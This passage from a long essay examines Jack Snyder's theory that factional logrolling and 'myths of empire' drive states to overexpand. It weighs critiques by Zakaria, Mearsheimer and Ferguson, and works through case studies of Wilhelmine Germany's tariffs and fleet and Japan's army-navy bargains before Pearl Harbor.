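With *a* at 1, the factions could strike a better bargain than the package of three. Two factions could each pay the third 3 to give up its project. The sponsors would then have 3 each and the third faction would have 2, so all of them would do better than +1. But a navy has no obvious way to pay an army for giving up a war plan, whereas it can offer to support the army's project.

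In real coalitions, factions trade for some policies and control others on their own. An army may be able to write its war plan with little oversight, while a navy needs parliament to pay for its ships. When *a* is 1.2, a faction that expects the other two to go ahead regardless will sign a package that leaves it at −0.8. Historians who find its signature may conclude that it wanted the result.

The example also leaves out everyone else in the country. Suppose that, when *a* is 1, the three projects impose a loss of 27 on the general public. Each faction still gains 1, but the country as a whole is 24 worse off. The coalition has judged its own interests correctly and is exploiting the public, and much of the theory requires nothing more. Only Snyder's claim that the elites trapped themselves requires the factions themselves to end up with a net loss. This could happen under separate control,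 or if the factions agreed to all three projects believing that *a* was 1 when it was really 1.2.

### The myths of empire

Snyder calls the recurring false arguments that security requires expansion "myths of empire." His book groups them under the ideas that gains and losses build on each other, that attackers have the advantage, and that threats make other states cooperate. His 2003 essay lists eight. They can be compared with the quantities in the three-faction example because each makes expansion look more valuable, resistance weaker, or standing still worse.

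Some myths exaggerate the benefits of expansion. In the El Dorado myth, a poorly known region holds great wealth that is easy to seize. German imperialists imagined that central Africa would strengthen their country as India had supposedly strengthened Britain. A related argument is that conquest makes up for the resources it uses by supplying new ones for the next war. Snyder thinks this argument is most tempting to states that can produce almost everything they need to fight, as Japan's expansionists believed theirs could. The promised benefit can also be moral, as in France's civilizing mission.

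Other myths make resistance look weaker than it is. Believers in offensive advantage think the attacker wins by choosing the time and place of battle. Snyder replies that weaker armies normally defend because holding one's own ground is easier than taking someone else's. People defending their homes also usually care more about the outcome.

In the paper tiger myth, an enemy is deadly if left alone but easy to scare or defeat. Japanese militarists thought the United States was so aggressive that Japan needed a huge empire to resist it, yet so irresolute that one sharp blow might keep it from fighting back. The bandwagon myth is that other states will join the stronger side. Soviet leaders expected forceful action in places like Berlin and Cuba to win them allies, but it helped unite their opponents. The closely related myth of big stick diplomacy is that a state can make friends by threatening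 them.

According to the domino theory, any small loss will lead to a chain of larger ones, so inaction looks disastrous. In 1898 a French expedition was heading for Fashoda, a remote outpost on the upper Nile. British leaders feared that France would dam the river there and ruin Egypt. They feared that Egypt would then revolt and Britain would lose the Suez Canal, which would cut the navy off from India, and that India would rebel and bring down the British economy. Snyder dismisses every step, but both governments found the argument plausible enough to come close to war, and even Lord Salisbury, Britain's skeptical prime minister, accepted it.

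Fear of a shift in power works in a similar way. Attacking a rival now may seem safer than facing a stronger one in ten years, even though an attack turns a possible enemy into a certain one and gives other states a reason to help the rival. Bismarck compared preventive war to "committing suicide from fear of death." In the three-faction example, a faction that expects to lose 5 through inaction will accept −0.8.

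The last myth on Snyder's list is that strategy involves no tradeoffs. Advocates of expansion tend to argue all at once that the enemy is dangerous but weak, that allies will come along, and that the conquered people will be grateful. Snyder thinks this is a sign that people made up the arguments after choosing the policy, because real decisions seldom have every consideration on one side. The myth is also very convenient for a coalition. An army and a navy, for example, compete for money, and each makes enemies that the other may have to fight, so a leader who admitted the tradeoffs would have to tell one of them to wait.

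A coalition needs such myths because it can't ask the public to pay for a war to keep grain prices high or advance admirals' careers. The claim that national survival is at stake gives people who gain nothing from the projects a reason to support them, and gives the partners a common cause when their projects are largely unrelated. Snyder notes that both the groups and the statesmen who had to reconcile their programs spread the myths.

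Leaders can have reasons to spread myths of empire even without a cartelized coalition. After the French Revolution, a series of unstable governments gained short-term popularity by exaggerating the danger from neighboring monarchies and from traitors at home. Napoleon then used the same tactic systematically. So a government's use of these myths is not enough to show that factions are trading support behind it.

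### Blowback, or honest error from the start

Blowback, a term Snyder takes from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, occurs when people come to believe arguments that were at first only useful politically. Snyder writes that the ministers of Kaiser Wilhelm II, Germany's last emperor, knew they were manipulating the public. Their audiences, including the generation that later formed the Nazi movement, believed what they heard. Some people who believe such propaganda eventually gain power themselves, and by then everyone may have forgotten why the argument first became popular.

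Belief in the myths would explain why a coalition doesn't stop when its policy starts to fail. Cynical leaders who understood the harm the policy was doing could in principle agree to cut back, but leaders who believe the myths will see foreign resistance as proof that the country was in danger all along. Even leaders who don't believe them may face a public that does and won't forgive a retreat.

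According to rival theories of misperception, leaders sincerely but mistakenly believed from the beginning that expansion brings safety. If so, trading between factions may affect who gets which ships and tariffs, but it is not the source of that belief.

Some of the best evidence for Snyder's theory is how governments treated unwelcome information. In Japan, a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' worldview. The government thanked the experts for their analysis and then fired them. Leaders who were merely mistaken ought to have found the board useful. Germany's secret documents also suggest that leaders weren't merely mistaken, because at least some officers must have known about weaknesses that the public didn't.

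Snyder's other evidence is weaker. The directors of the Krupp steelworks funded the German Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet that would need a lot of steel. This shows they had a motive, but people also fund ideas they believe. Snyder also cites Condoleezza Rice, who wrote in 2000 that the threat of retaliation would keep Iraq from using weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, the administration she served argued that such states could not be deterred. He suspects that the argument was made to fit the policy, but the attacks of September 11 came in between and could have sincerely changed officials' minds.

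Some believers appear to have been sincere early on. Ishiwara Kanji, a Japanese staff officer who later helped bring about the occupation of Manchuria, had decided by the early 1920s that all-out war with the United States was inevitable. Yet he counted on the Americans to stay passive while Japan gathered the resources to fight them. Snyder treats such contradictions as a mark of rationalization, but people can sincerely hold contradictory beliefs, especially when both are convenient. Fashoda is another difficulty for the theory, because Britain was not cartelized, yet its leaders believed a very far-fetched story.

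Interests can also shape which beliefs spread without anyone lying. A navy is likely to promote officers who sincerely think battleships decide wars, and a shipbuilder is likely to pay for the speeches of a professor who already shares that view. Every speaker may be honest, but money and promotion determine which opinions the public hears. This selection probably explains more than deliberate deception does. It fits Snyder's main argument fairly well, but not the stronger claim that leaders invented the myths and later forgot they had done so.

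Blowback also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory is consistent with both cynical leaders and sincere ones, who might have been taken in by older propaganda. The order of events is a better test. If Snyder is right, an argument should become politically useful to some group before it becomes a common belief. If most leaders held the belief before any coalition had a use for it, honest error is the better explanation.

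How states respond to failure is another test. Snyder writes that Soviet leaders retreated when the United States did not behave as they had expected, whereas the Germans and Japanese kept pushing. Human psychology was presumably much the same in all three countries, so honest error alone can't easily explain the difference, but their political systems might. However, this comparison covers only three countries, and they differed in many other ways, including that the Soviet Union faced a nuclear-armed opponent.

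### Objections to the logic

Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, reviewed Snyder's book for the *American Political Science Review* in 1992. The publisher's excerpt from that journal describes the book as the best-developed theory to date of how domestic politics causes international conflict. Kapstein (1995) reviewed it in *Is realism dead?* alongside two other books on the domestic sources of foreign policy, and recommended Fareed Zakaria's 1992 review essay, *Realism and Domestic Politics*, as "penetrating."

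Zakaria criticized defensive realism, the view that states mostly want security and that the international system usually rewards moderation. Snyder had described his theory as consistent with this view. Zakaria objected that such theories end up explaining aggression entirely by domestic politics. If the system always rewards moderation, then every aggressive policy looks like a disorder inside the state, and the analyst never seriously asks whether outside pressure could have produced it.

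Zakaria later developed an alternative in *From Wealth to Power*. According to a review by the Foundation for Economic Education, the book compares defensive realism with an older theory in which nations expand whenever they can. In that theory, a rich country uses a large army because it can support one, even if no steel firms or landowners push it to.

Zakaria's objection is strong against the view that all expansion is a sign of domestic failure, but weaker against Snyder's narrower claim about states that keep expanding after it has begun to hurt them. Wealth can explain why a country starts to expand, but not why one rich country stops when it meets resistance and another doesn't. In the later *Realist-Liberal Divide?*, Snyder calls his essays broadly realist about power and broadly liberal about how institutions develop. Whether that mixture still counts as realism matters little for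 whether his theory is true.

A more damaging objection is that expansion may not unite a state's rivals against it. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* explains that John Mearsheimer, who thinks great powers are right to seek dominance, denies that a state seeking it is bound to provoke such a response. If opposing coalitions often fail to form, leaders who expected weak resistance were making a reasonable guess that could turn out wrong, rather than believing a myth. In the example with three factions, they were guessing at *a* before anyone could know it.

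The bandwagon myth is open to a similar doubt. The note-taker at Wikisum asks whether it is a myth, and Kapstein cites work by the political scientist Randall Schweller on states that join the stronger side for profit. If some states do this, expecting support is sometimes sensible. Snyder can reply that German and Japanese leaders believed an extreme version, in which they could win states over by threatening them. But his argument then depends on how far leaders exaggerated, which is much harder to measure than whether they were wrong.

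Overexpansion is difficult to identify without hindsight. Suppose a state that goes to war has a 40 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 60 percent chance of losing 50. The average result is a gain of 10, so a government that cares only about averages should fight, although it will probably lose. If it loses, historians will see a ruined country and may look for a faction to blame. Mearsheimer defends Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 in roughly this way. According to LFC in the comments on *Quote of the day*, he calls it a calculated risk that almost succeeded.

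The political scientist Dale Copeland takes a position between the two camps. Responsible Statecraft quotes him as saying that a rational state may need to expand as a hedge against future threats, but that expansion defeats its purpose if it creates those threats. The state has to estimate how hostile others will become, and it may get this wrong even if no faction misleads it.

The best answer to the hindsight problem is to ask what people knew when they decided. Secret staff papers that predicted a defeat are much stronger evidence of a bad decision than the defeat itself, and so are advisers' warnings of a coalition before it formed. What the government did after the first warnings came true also matters. A government that took one bad gamble may have been unlucky, but one that responded to each new enemy by provoking another needs further explanation, and Snyder's theory works best on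 cases like this.

Even there, Snyder's theory is better at explaining how a state gets surrounded than why its leaders then choose a major war. A reader of LFC's post objects that German elites went to war knowing that defeat would probably bring revolution. Grain tariffs and naval contracts were not worth that risk to the people who profited from them. The reader thinks fear of sharing power with the lower classes shaped how these elites saw everything. Snyder can answer with blowback, or with the fact that the groups had by then lost their safer options, but both answers go beyond the original explanation, in which groups trade support for each other's projects.

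Kelly objects, more practically, that the theory has almost too many parts. It runs from late development through heavy industry, cartels, coalitions and propaganda to encirclement and war, and a case that contradicts one step can still seem to fit the rest. Duck of Minerva notes that Snyder himself admits the theory can't explain empires before industrialization, though these too sometimes expanded until they collapsed. Only one of his five main cases, Japan, lies outside the West. With so few cases and so many steps, the theory needs detailed evidence that particular groups made particular trades, and that these trades, rather than some shared belief, produced the policy.

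## Germany before 1914

Germany fits the outline of Snyder's theory very well. It had strong interest groups that needed one another's votes, and by 1907 Russia, France and Britain had lined up against it. Historians have argued since 1930 about whether trading between the groups helped cause that alignment.

The constitution that Bismarck designed in 1871 determined which projects needed a deal between factions. Men over 25 elected the Reichstag, the national parliament. The emperor chose the chancellor, who could stay in office without a Reichstag majority. The chancellor needed a majority to pass a tariff or pay for a battleship, but the Reichstag never voted on the army's war plans.

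### The factions and their projects

Snyder treats the navy and heavy industry as partners, but they wanted somewhat different things:

| Faction | What it wanted | What it could give the others | Whom its project antagonized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners east of the Elbe | Grain tariffs | Conservative votes in the Reichstag | Russia |
| Heavy industry | Iron tariffs, later naval contracts | Support for grain tariffs, money for campaigns | Britain, through the fleet |
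| Navy | A large battle fleet | Orders for steel, a popular national cause | Britain |
| Army | Freedom to plan an offensive war | Acceptance of the navy's growing budget | France and Belgium |

The landowners, known as Junkers, grew rye and wheat on large estates. *"Agrarians" versus "Industrializers"* (Lebovics, 1967) describes how growers in Russia, America, Austria-Hungary and Argentina began to undersell German grain in the early 1870s, first abroad and then in Germany. Russia sold a lot of grain to Germany, so it was bound to resent a grain tariff.

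Expensive grain was a cost for the steelmakers because their workers ate bread and would ask for higher wages. But the steelmakers had political reasons to get along with the landowners. In the passage that *Quote of the day* reprints, Snyder writes that heavy industry subsidized mass political groups and blocked a liberal alliance between workers and exporters.

The steel firms profited from the fleet, but they did not control the navy. The navy's administrative office usually got what it wanted from suppliers. It secured some improvements in price and quality even from the Krupp and Dillingen works, which together had a monopoly on armor plate.

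The army's plan was named after Alfred von Schlieffen, who headed the General Staff until the beginning of 1906. It called for Germany to attack France through Belgium, win quickly and then turn on Russia. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, so the plan risked adding a third great power to a war that already had two fronts.

### From the first tariff to encirclement

A financial crash in 1873 ended the boom that had followed German unification. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *No more free trade*, lobbyists urged Bismarck to give up free trade, and on July 12, 1879, the Reichstag passed tariffs on iron and grain, along with wood, tobacco, tea and coffee. Historians call the alliance behind this law the marriage or coalition of iron and rye.

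The Reichstag raised the grain duty from an initial 10 marks a ton to 50 by 1887, while Russia was raising its own tariffs. German exports to Russia fell from 215 million marks in 1880 to 124 million in 1887, according to government figures that Torp (2010) cites in *The "Coalition of 'Rye and Iron'" under the Pressure of Globalization*.

In 1890, Germany declined to renew its Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, in which each had promised to stay neutral in most wars involving the other. Russia, which had wanted to renew it, then turned to France for money and military security, and by early 1894 Russia and France were allies. Country Studies' *Foreign Policy in the Wilhelmine Era* wrongly attributes the treaty's end to German trade policy and a Russian refusal to renew.

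The dates fit poorly with the claim that grain tariffs turned Russia into an enemy. While France and Russia were completing their alliance, Chancellor Leo von Caprivi was lowering the grain duties in a series of trade treaties, including one with Russia in 1894. The earlier tariffs had damaged relations with Russia, but Russia joined France when German landowners were losing the argument over tariffs in Berlin. The landowners were so angry that they founded a powerful lobby, the Agrarian League, in 1893.

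Alfred von Tirpitz took over the naval office in 1897 and called Britain Germany's most dangerous enemy. The first navy law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, 8 coastal battleships, 12 large cruisers and 30 small ones, at 58 million marks a year for seven years, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. The second, in 1900, doubled the planned number of battleships to 38.

Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three that Britain had. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, explains that this ratio would have given Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

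In December 1902 the Reichstag passed a new tariff that raised the grain duties again, to at least 50 marks a ton for rye and 55 for wheat. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Germans called the result encirclement.

The German fleet explains why Britain stayed close to France and Russia after 1907 better than it explains why Britain reached these two settlements with them in the first place. Bönker finds that until well after 1906, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. They began to treat Germany as a main threat only after Japan had destroyed much of the Russian navy and Germany had passed further navy bills in 1906 and 1908. British diplomats, though, may have worried about Germany sooner than the planners did.

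The naval race went badly for Germany. In 1906, Germany planned to build three large ships a year, now of the bigger dreadnought type, and in 1908 it moved to four. Its naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909. Britain responded with a huge building program and raised taxes to pay for it. When the war began, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

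Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor from 1900 to 1909, had supported the fleet from the start, but by 1908 he had begun to doubt it. He asked Tirpitz whether Germany needed to fear a British attack before the fleet was ready, and he concluded that Germany couldn't afford both a strong army and a strong navy. Tirpitz refused to give way, and the emperor backed him. Bönker writes that Tirpitz in effect had a veto and used it to block every attempt by successive chancellors to reach a deal with Britain.

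A veto preserves existing policy. By 1908 the fleet's future growth was already written into law, so Tirpitz's veto protected the naval buildup from the people who now wanted to stop it.

### Kehr's bargain

The idea that German elites traded a fleet for tariffs comes from Eckart Kehr, a Marxist historian who published a book on battleship building and party politics in 1930. Kehr argued that industry got its ships, the landowners got their grain duties, and both got an ally against the socialist workers' movement. His argument became influential a generation later. Hans-Ulrich Wehler edited a collection of Kehr's essays in 1965, and in 1971 Volker Berghahn interpreted Tirpitz's whole naval program as a strategy for managing a political crisis at home.

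This was a logroll only if the landowners supported ships they would otherwise have opposed and the industrialists supported grain duties they would otherwise have opposed. The landowners would also have had to wait for their part of the deal, since the navy laws passed in 1898 and 1900 and the tariff only in 1902. In 1974, the historian Geoff Eley challenged the supposed connection between the first navy law and the alliance of landowners and industry, and Torp lists him among the main critics of Kehr's account.

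Members of the Reichstag had many other reasons to vote for ships. The emperor loved the navy, and so did much of the educated middle class. Events abroad also strengthened the case for ships. Grimmer-Solem (2019), in *The High Seas Fleet and Power Politics*, points out that the Spanish-American War of 1898 and a dispute with the Americans and British over Samoa both showed how little diplomatic weight Germany had with its tiny navy.

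According to Schools History's *David Kaiser on the aims of German expansionism*, Bülow's main concern when he introduced the second navy law in December 1899 was that other powers would divide up the world's weaker empires and leave Germany behind. His speech to parliament is weak evidence of motive, since Snyder's theory predicts that leaders will give such reasons in public whatever their real aims. But the historian David Kaiser found a preoccupation with the Spanish-American War throughout Bülow's remarks, which a politician who only wanted to please steelmakers would hardly have needed.

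Tirpitz also had a domestic motive. Epkenhans (2004), in *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie 1897-1914*, describes a hope that successful power politics and general prosperity would absorb the social strains of rapid industrial growth. This supports the part of Kehr's account that ties the fleet to domestic politics, but it does not require a trade, because a government can build ships to impress voters without promising the landowners anything.

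The landowners and industrialists also lacked a majority of their own. The political scientist Frank Haege analyzed Reichstag votes and found that the arrival of the Catholic Centre Party in 1871 permanently changed the pattern of conflict. Members had differed mainly along a single line from liberal to conservative, but now their positions on economic questions no longer matched their positions on how Germany should be governed. The navy laws needed Centre votes, so a deal between landowners and industrialists alone could not have passed them.

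### The tariff votes

In *Parties and interests in the 'marriage of iron and rye'* (1998), Schonhardt-Bailey tested the alliance statistically. Her data, published as *19th Century Germany Data* (1998), cover four important Reichstag votes between 1879 and 1902. She combined the votes with local economic data, such as the amount of land growing wheat and rye, the number of cows, and the amount of heavy and light industry in each region.

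A deputy may vote for a tariff because his district wants it or because his party does, and the party may have adopted its position because of districts like his. Schonhardt-Bailey therefore treated a district's interests as affecting the vote partly through party. She compared three explanations of the alliance using several methods, from simple tables to conditional logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a particular vote.

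She found that the influence of party and local interests varied over time, and she concluded that explaining this change would be more useful than trying to separate the two completely. The political scientist Ronald Rogowski's model of trade politics helped explain the votes over the long run, though some of them didn't fit it in the short run.

In Rogowski's model, the owners of a country's scarce resources want protection from imports. Germany was short of land compared with the rest of the world, so landowners had a lasting reason to want tariffs. As Germany accumulated capital, however, its industrialists had less to fear from foreign competition and more to gain from exports. Their alliance with the landowners, which made sense to both sides in 1879, could therefore have become a burden to the industrialists by 1902.

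Industry was also becoming more divided. In 1879, regions with a lot of heavy industry tended to have a lot of light industry too, with a correlation of 0.53 (1 would be a perfect match). By 1902 the correlation had fallen to 0.32. A deputy from a textile region probably had less and less reason to vote as the steelmakers wished.

These findings make a stable alliance over all 23 years unlikely. They are less informative about Kehr's main claim, because all four votes were on trade policy. The votes can be used to test whether the iron industry supported rye growers, but not whether rye growers supported the fleet.

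Torp reinterprets the alliance by examining how globalization affected its members. Cheap foreign grain made farmers want higher tariffs, while growing world trade made exporters want treaties that kept foreign markets open. The government had to satisfy both groups, and by the time it was preparing the 1902 tariff, its ministers were divided.

The main association of German industrialists was divided as well. The historian Hartmut Kaelble identified three groups inside it, only one of which he called "agrarian industrialists." For 1902, Torp cites a newspaper article about an alliance between free traders and agrarians, and articles in the Agrarian League's own paper about reducing industrial tariffs. Partners in a working logroll do not usually attack each other's half of the deal. The League also opposed the final bill because it thought the grain duties were still too low.

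Peasants wanted protection as well as the Junkers. Lebovics estimates that more than a third of Germans still lived from agriculture in 1895, and that peasants worked about 70 percent of the farmland. They gained less from the grain duties than the Junkers did, because the prices of livestock and other goods that peasants often sold had held up better than grain prices. Even so, protection had millions of rural supporters, so it was not simply the work of a small cartel.

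Berman (2001), in *Modernization in Historical Perspective*, reports a broader change in how historians see the period. Eley and David Blackbourn argued in the 1980s that the German middle class had won more victories than earlier historians had thought, and that historians had compared Germany with an idealized Britain and France. If the middle class was stronger than Snyder thought, some of the enthusiasm for the fleet came from voters themselves rather than from manipulation by elites.

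The 1879 tariff is the best evidence of actual logrolling. It put iron and grain duties in one law, so supporters of each duty had to vote for the other to get their own. Even so, the landowners may have given up less in the bargain than it seems. Torp cites the historian Wolfram Pyta, who concluded that farmers' organizations in the late 1870s cared more about lowering property taxes than about tariffs. The evidence of a similar exchange over the fleet is much weaker.

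### Ferguson's case that Germany armed too little

Niall Ferguson argues that domestic politics made Germany spend too little on defense, whereas Snyder's theory leads one to expect a state that does too much. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* reprints parts of his 1994 article on the subject. In his view, German leaders went to war in 1914 because they were convinced that they could not win the arms race against France and Russia. He thinks they were right about the arms race, but that Germany could have avoided the problem by spending more.

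The size of the army supports his argument. *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* (Rowe 1999) gives its peacetime strength as 557,000 men in 1896 and only 607,000 in 1910. In 1911, Germany conscripted 53 percent of available candidates, while France conscripted 84 percent. The German army had too few troops to carry out the Schlieffen plan. New laws in 1912 and 1913 raised its strength to 761,000.

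Germany could have afforded to spend more on its armed forces. Tooze notes in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?* that major powers rarely spent more than 3 to 5 percent of national income on their armed forces before 1914. The obstacle was the tax system. The national government funded itself mainly through tariffs, consumption taxes, loans and contributions from the German states. When Bülow tried to introduce a national inheritance tax in 1908 and 1909, rich landowners fought it fiercely, and its failure contributed to his resignation.

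The emperor declared in December 1912 that Germans would make any sacrifice for defense, but Ferguson argues that the Prussian Conservatives and the defenders of states' rights were the least willing to pay, and that together they limited national revenue. By the summer of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was telling the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it still had a chance. If Ferguson is right, a better-armed Germany would have been less frightened, and war would have been less likely.

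Ferguson's later book *The Pity of War*, quoted in The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), adds that even a very small disadvantage, or perhaps only the prospect of one, could push the losing side toward war. This strengthens his argument in one way, because a modest increase in spending might have calmed German leaders, but it also makes the argument more fragile, because a modest Russian response could have frightened them again.

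Defenders of Snyder can answer that a state overexpands when it makes more enemies than it can handle, and that Germany did so partly because its army was too small. They can attribute both the enemies and the small army to logrolling, since factions that can get their own projects without bearing the costs should agree on projects more easily than on taxes. The landowners wanted tariff protection, and the Conservatives voted for ships, but they refused to pay an inheritance tax.

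The army's leaders caused some of the shortage themselves by preferring recruits from the countryside, because they feared that urban workers would bring socialism into the ranks. A reader of LFC's post suggests that the fleet appealed to conservative elites partly because it kept up military spending without enlarging the army. A larger army would have needed more officers, perhaps including Jews or social democrats.

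This answer is good but incomplete. The navy got large increases for more than a decade while the army hardly grew, so Germany chose between them instead of giving both what they wanted, though nobody seems to have made the choice very deliberately. The theory explains the ambition of Germany's war plan better than it explains the plan's lack of troops.

Rowe has another explanation for the lack of troops. As trade expanded, workers could earn more in civilian jobs, which made it harder for governments to recruit or conscript them. Britain missed its recruiting targets, and desertion and draft evasion rose in France. This suggests that some of the strain was unrelated to German factions. But France had a similar economy and still conscripted a much larger share of its young men, so German politics must account for much of the difference.

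Ferguson's proposal also assumes that other countries would not have matched a German buildup. Germany's army laws of 1912 and 1913 did not make Moltke feel safe, because France and Russia were expanding their armies too. A larger increase ten years earlier might have worked better, or it might have started the land arms race sooner.

### How the factions came out

By 1907 the landowners had their tariffs, the steel firms had their contracts, and the navy had its ships. None of these three factions had wanted Russia, France and Britain to work together against Germany, but there is little sign that any would have given up its own project to prevent it, and Tirpitz clearly would not have. For these factions, encirclement was probably an outcome that no one chose, in the weak sense of that phrase.

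The army is harder to fit into the logrolling model. It had its war plan, but the fleet took money that could have paid for soldiers and gave Britain another reason to side with France. The army may have been worse off than if none of the factions had carried out its project. But it never needed to accept the other factions' projects in exchange for its plan, because it wrote the plan alone. The plan was also partly a response to encirclement, since France and Russia were already allies when Schlieffen designed it.

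By 1919 every faction had lost far more than it had gained. The monarchy had fallen, which ended the Junkers' privileged place in Prussian politics. The steelmakers had lost the iron ore of Lorraine. The peace treaty limited the army to 100,000 men, and German crews had sunk most of their own fleet at Scapa Flow, where the British were holding it. Every faction would have been better off without the tariffs, the fleet, the war plan and the war.

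The projects were only loosely linked to the war, so this case does not clearly fit the strong sense. Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to fight in 1914, though losing it added to the panic that made German leaders willing to take risks. Business interests in every country, including Germany, opposed the war. A small circle around the emperor chose it, mostly for the military reasons that Moltke gave. Nobody has found a trade in which the landowners or steelmakers gave their support for it.

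## Japan from 1936 to the war in the Pacific

Historians have to infer most of the bargains between Germany's factions, but Japan's army and navy wrote many of theirs down. Between 1936 and 1943 the two services reached a series of agreements on strategy, and in most of them adopted both services' plans instead of choosing one.

The army considered the Soviet Union its main enemy and wanted Manchuria as a base and a source of raw materials for fighting it. The navy prepared for war with the United States. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart explains that the constitution made the emperor responsible for defense. Since the emperor was a figurehead, the army and navy set defense policy in practice, and the prime minister had no say in it.

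A prime minister could not dismiss his war or navy minister. If one of them refused to cooperate, the prime minister had to win him over or resign with the whole cabinet. The cabinet and the two general staffs settled important questions at liaison conferences, and the emperor then approved the results at an imperial conference. Each service could therefore block a decision it strongly opposed, but nobody regularly decided which enemy Japan should prepare for first. The high command's plans from the 1930s assumed that Japan would never fight more than one enemy at a time.

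### Adding the south to the north

In August 1936, the cabinet of Hirota Koki informally reported a set of principles to the emperor. Japan would secure its position on the Asian mainland and extend its influence as far as the South Seas. *Hirota Cabinet's National and Foreign Policies* called for an army strong enough to resist whatever forces the Soviet Union could use in the Far East, and a navy strong enough to command the western Pacific against the US Navy. Each service could therefore ask for more whenever its foreign rival grew stronger.

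The part of the document on foreign policy sets a priority. For the time being, Japan would concentrate on the Soviet threat, try to improve relations with the United States, and expand southward only gradually and peacefully. The part on armaments sets no such priority, and Japan planned to build a fleet to fight the United States while trying to improve relations with it.

The following year Japan went to war in China, and the army could not finish that war. In the spring of 1940, Germany overran the Netherlands and France, which left their colonies in Southeast Asia poorly defended. On July 27 a liaison conference adopted the *General Principles to Cope with the Changing World Situation*, under which Japan would settle the war in China and advance south when it had the chance. Shindo points out in *From the Offensive to the Defensive* that the army had never before agreed to an advance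 into Southeast Asia. The region had traditionally been the navy's responsibility, and fighting there could mean fighting the navy's main enemy.

The army had its own reasons to go south, though, so its agreement was not a logroll with the navy. It wanted the oil and other resources of the Dutch East Indies and Malaya to keep fighting in China.

The services disagreed about whom they would have to fight. The army thought Japan could attack the British and Dutch colonies while the United States stayed out, but the navy thought any war with Britain would bring in the Americans. In the July policy, the conference accommodated both views. Japan would try to limit the war to Britain but also prepare thoroughly for war with the United States. These preparations gave the navy a claim to more ships and supplies, although its leaders considered an American war almost unthinkable.

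The alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940 involved something closer to a trade. The navy, which had firmly opposed strengthening Japan's earlier pact with Germany, now accepted an alliance on the condition that Japan could decide for itself whether to enter a war. In exchange, it asked the government to complete preparations for war while using diplomacy to avoid one. The army had little reason to object to naval preparations. War Minister Tojo Hideki told officials discussing the alliance that a war with America would require only part of the army's strength.

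### Both directions at once

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, and some army officers wanted Japan to attack from the east. On July 2 an imperial conference decided that Japan would take bases in southern French Indochina and prepare for war with Britain and the United States. Japan would also prepare secretly for war with the Soviet Union, and attack it if the German invasion went well enough.

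The English translations of this decision differ on how willing Japan was to go to war with Britain and the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar account written from the navy's standpoint, has Japan "will not hesitate to declare war" on them for the sake of the southern advance. *Japanese Imperial Policy* gives a much weaker version, in which the possibility of becoming involved in such a war will not deter Japan.

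According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, even the stronger wording was not a decision for war, because another clause postponed any decision about using force and called for every diplomatic effort to keep the Americans out. This account is written from the side of the navy, which had an obvious reason to play down the threat, but the government did keep negotiating with Washington. The services had also chosen bold language partly to overcome the objections of Foreign Minister Matsuoka Yosuke, who kept changing his mind about the advance.

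The fourth clause required that any preparations in the north leave the basic preparations against Britain and the United States undisturbed. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* calls this the navy's reminder to the army not to divert military resources to a war with the Soviet Union. When Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro formed a new cabinet later that month, Navy Minister Oikawa Koshiro set similar conditions for staying in office. The cabinet had to follow the July 2 policy strictly and give particular emphasis to naval war preparations.

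Japan then acted on both halves of the policy. The army decided to mobilize half a million men for a possible attack on the Soviet Union, but never attacked, and Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Japan's leaders had thought there was at most an even chance that the Americans would break off economic relations.

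### The decision for war

Japan had enough oil for two years of peace or about a year and a half of war. On September 6, 1941, an imperial conference decided that Japan would complete its preparations for war by early October while it continued to negotiate. If the negotiations showed no prospect of success by then, Japan would decide on war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Policy outside the southern region would continue as already decided, according to the translation *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Japan's leaders were planning to fight three more countries without giving up the war in China or the possibility of one with the Soviet Union.

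Nobody at the conference dissented, partly because people could support the decision for opposite reasons. Konoe expected more from diplomacy than from war, while the army's leaders had a deadline they could hold him to.

The American reply of October 2 made clear that Japanese troops in China were a main obstacle to any settlement. Ten days later Konoe met the war, navy and foreign ministers and the head of the planning board at his house outside Tokyo. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* reproduces the minutes kept by Konoe's chief secretary. Oikawa said that Japan had to choose between war and diplomacy and stick to its choice, but that the prime minister should decide. Konoe preferred to go on negotiating. Tojo said he couldn't persuade the high command with such a subjective view, and Oikawa agreed. When Konoe said that he could not take responsibility for a war, Tojo reminded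 him that he had attended the September conference and approved the deadline.

The Japanese government's historical archive, JACAR, summarizes the army's records of the same meeting. These differ on some points, such as how hopeful the foreign minister was about an agreement, but they also show Oikawa giving no clear opinion and leaving the decision to Konoe. The confidential war diary contains the charge that his reticence was a "complete avoidance of responsibility."

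On October 14 Tojo called for the whole cabinet to resign, partly because nobody yet knew whether the navy had decided to fight. The cabinet resigned two days later, and Tojo became prime minister. The emperor told him to study the situation again without feeling bound by the September decision.

The liaison conference spent the last week of October on this review. According to *Conclusions Reached After Study*, the army was confident of taking the southern region, and the navy was confident about its first operations. But the navy had no decisive way to make the United States submit, so Japan had to expect a long war. Success would depend on whether Japan could maintain enough naval strength as the Americans built more ships. The study also found that Germany and Italy could give little help, that Japan could not keep the Americans out by attacking only the British and Dutch, and that war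 would strengthen China's will to resist.

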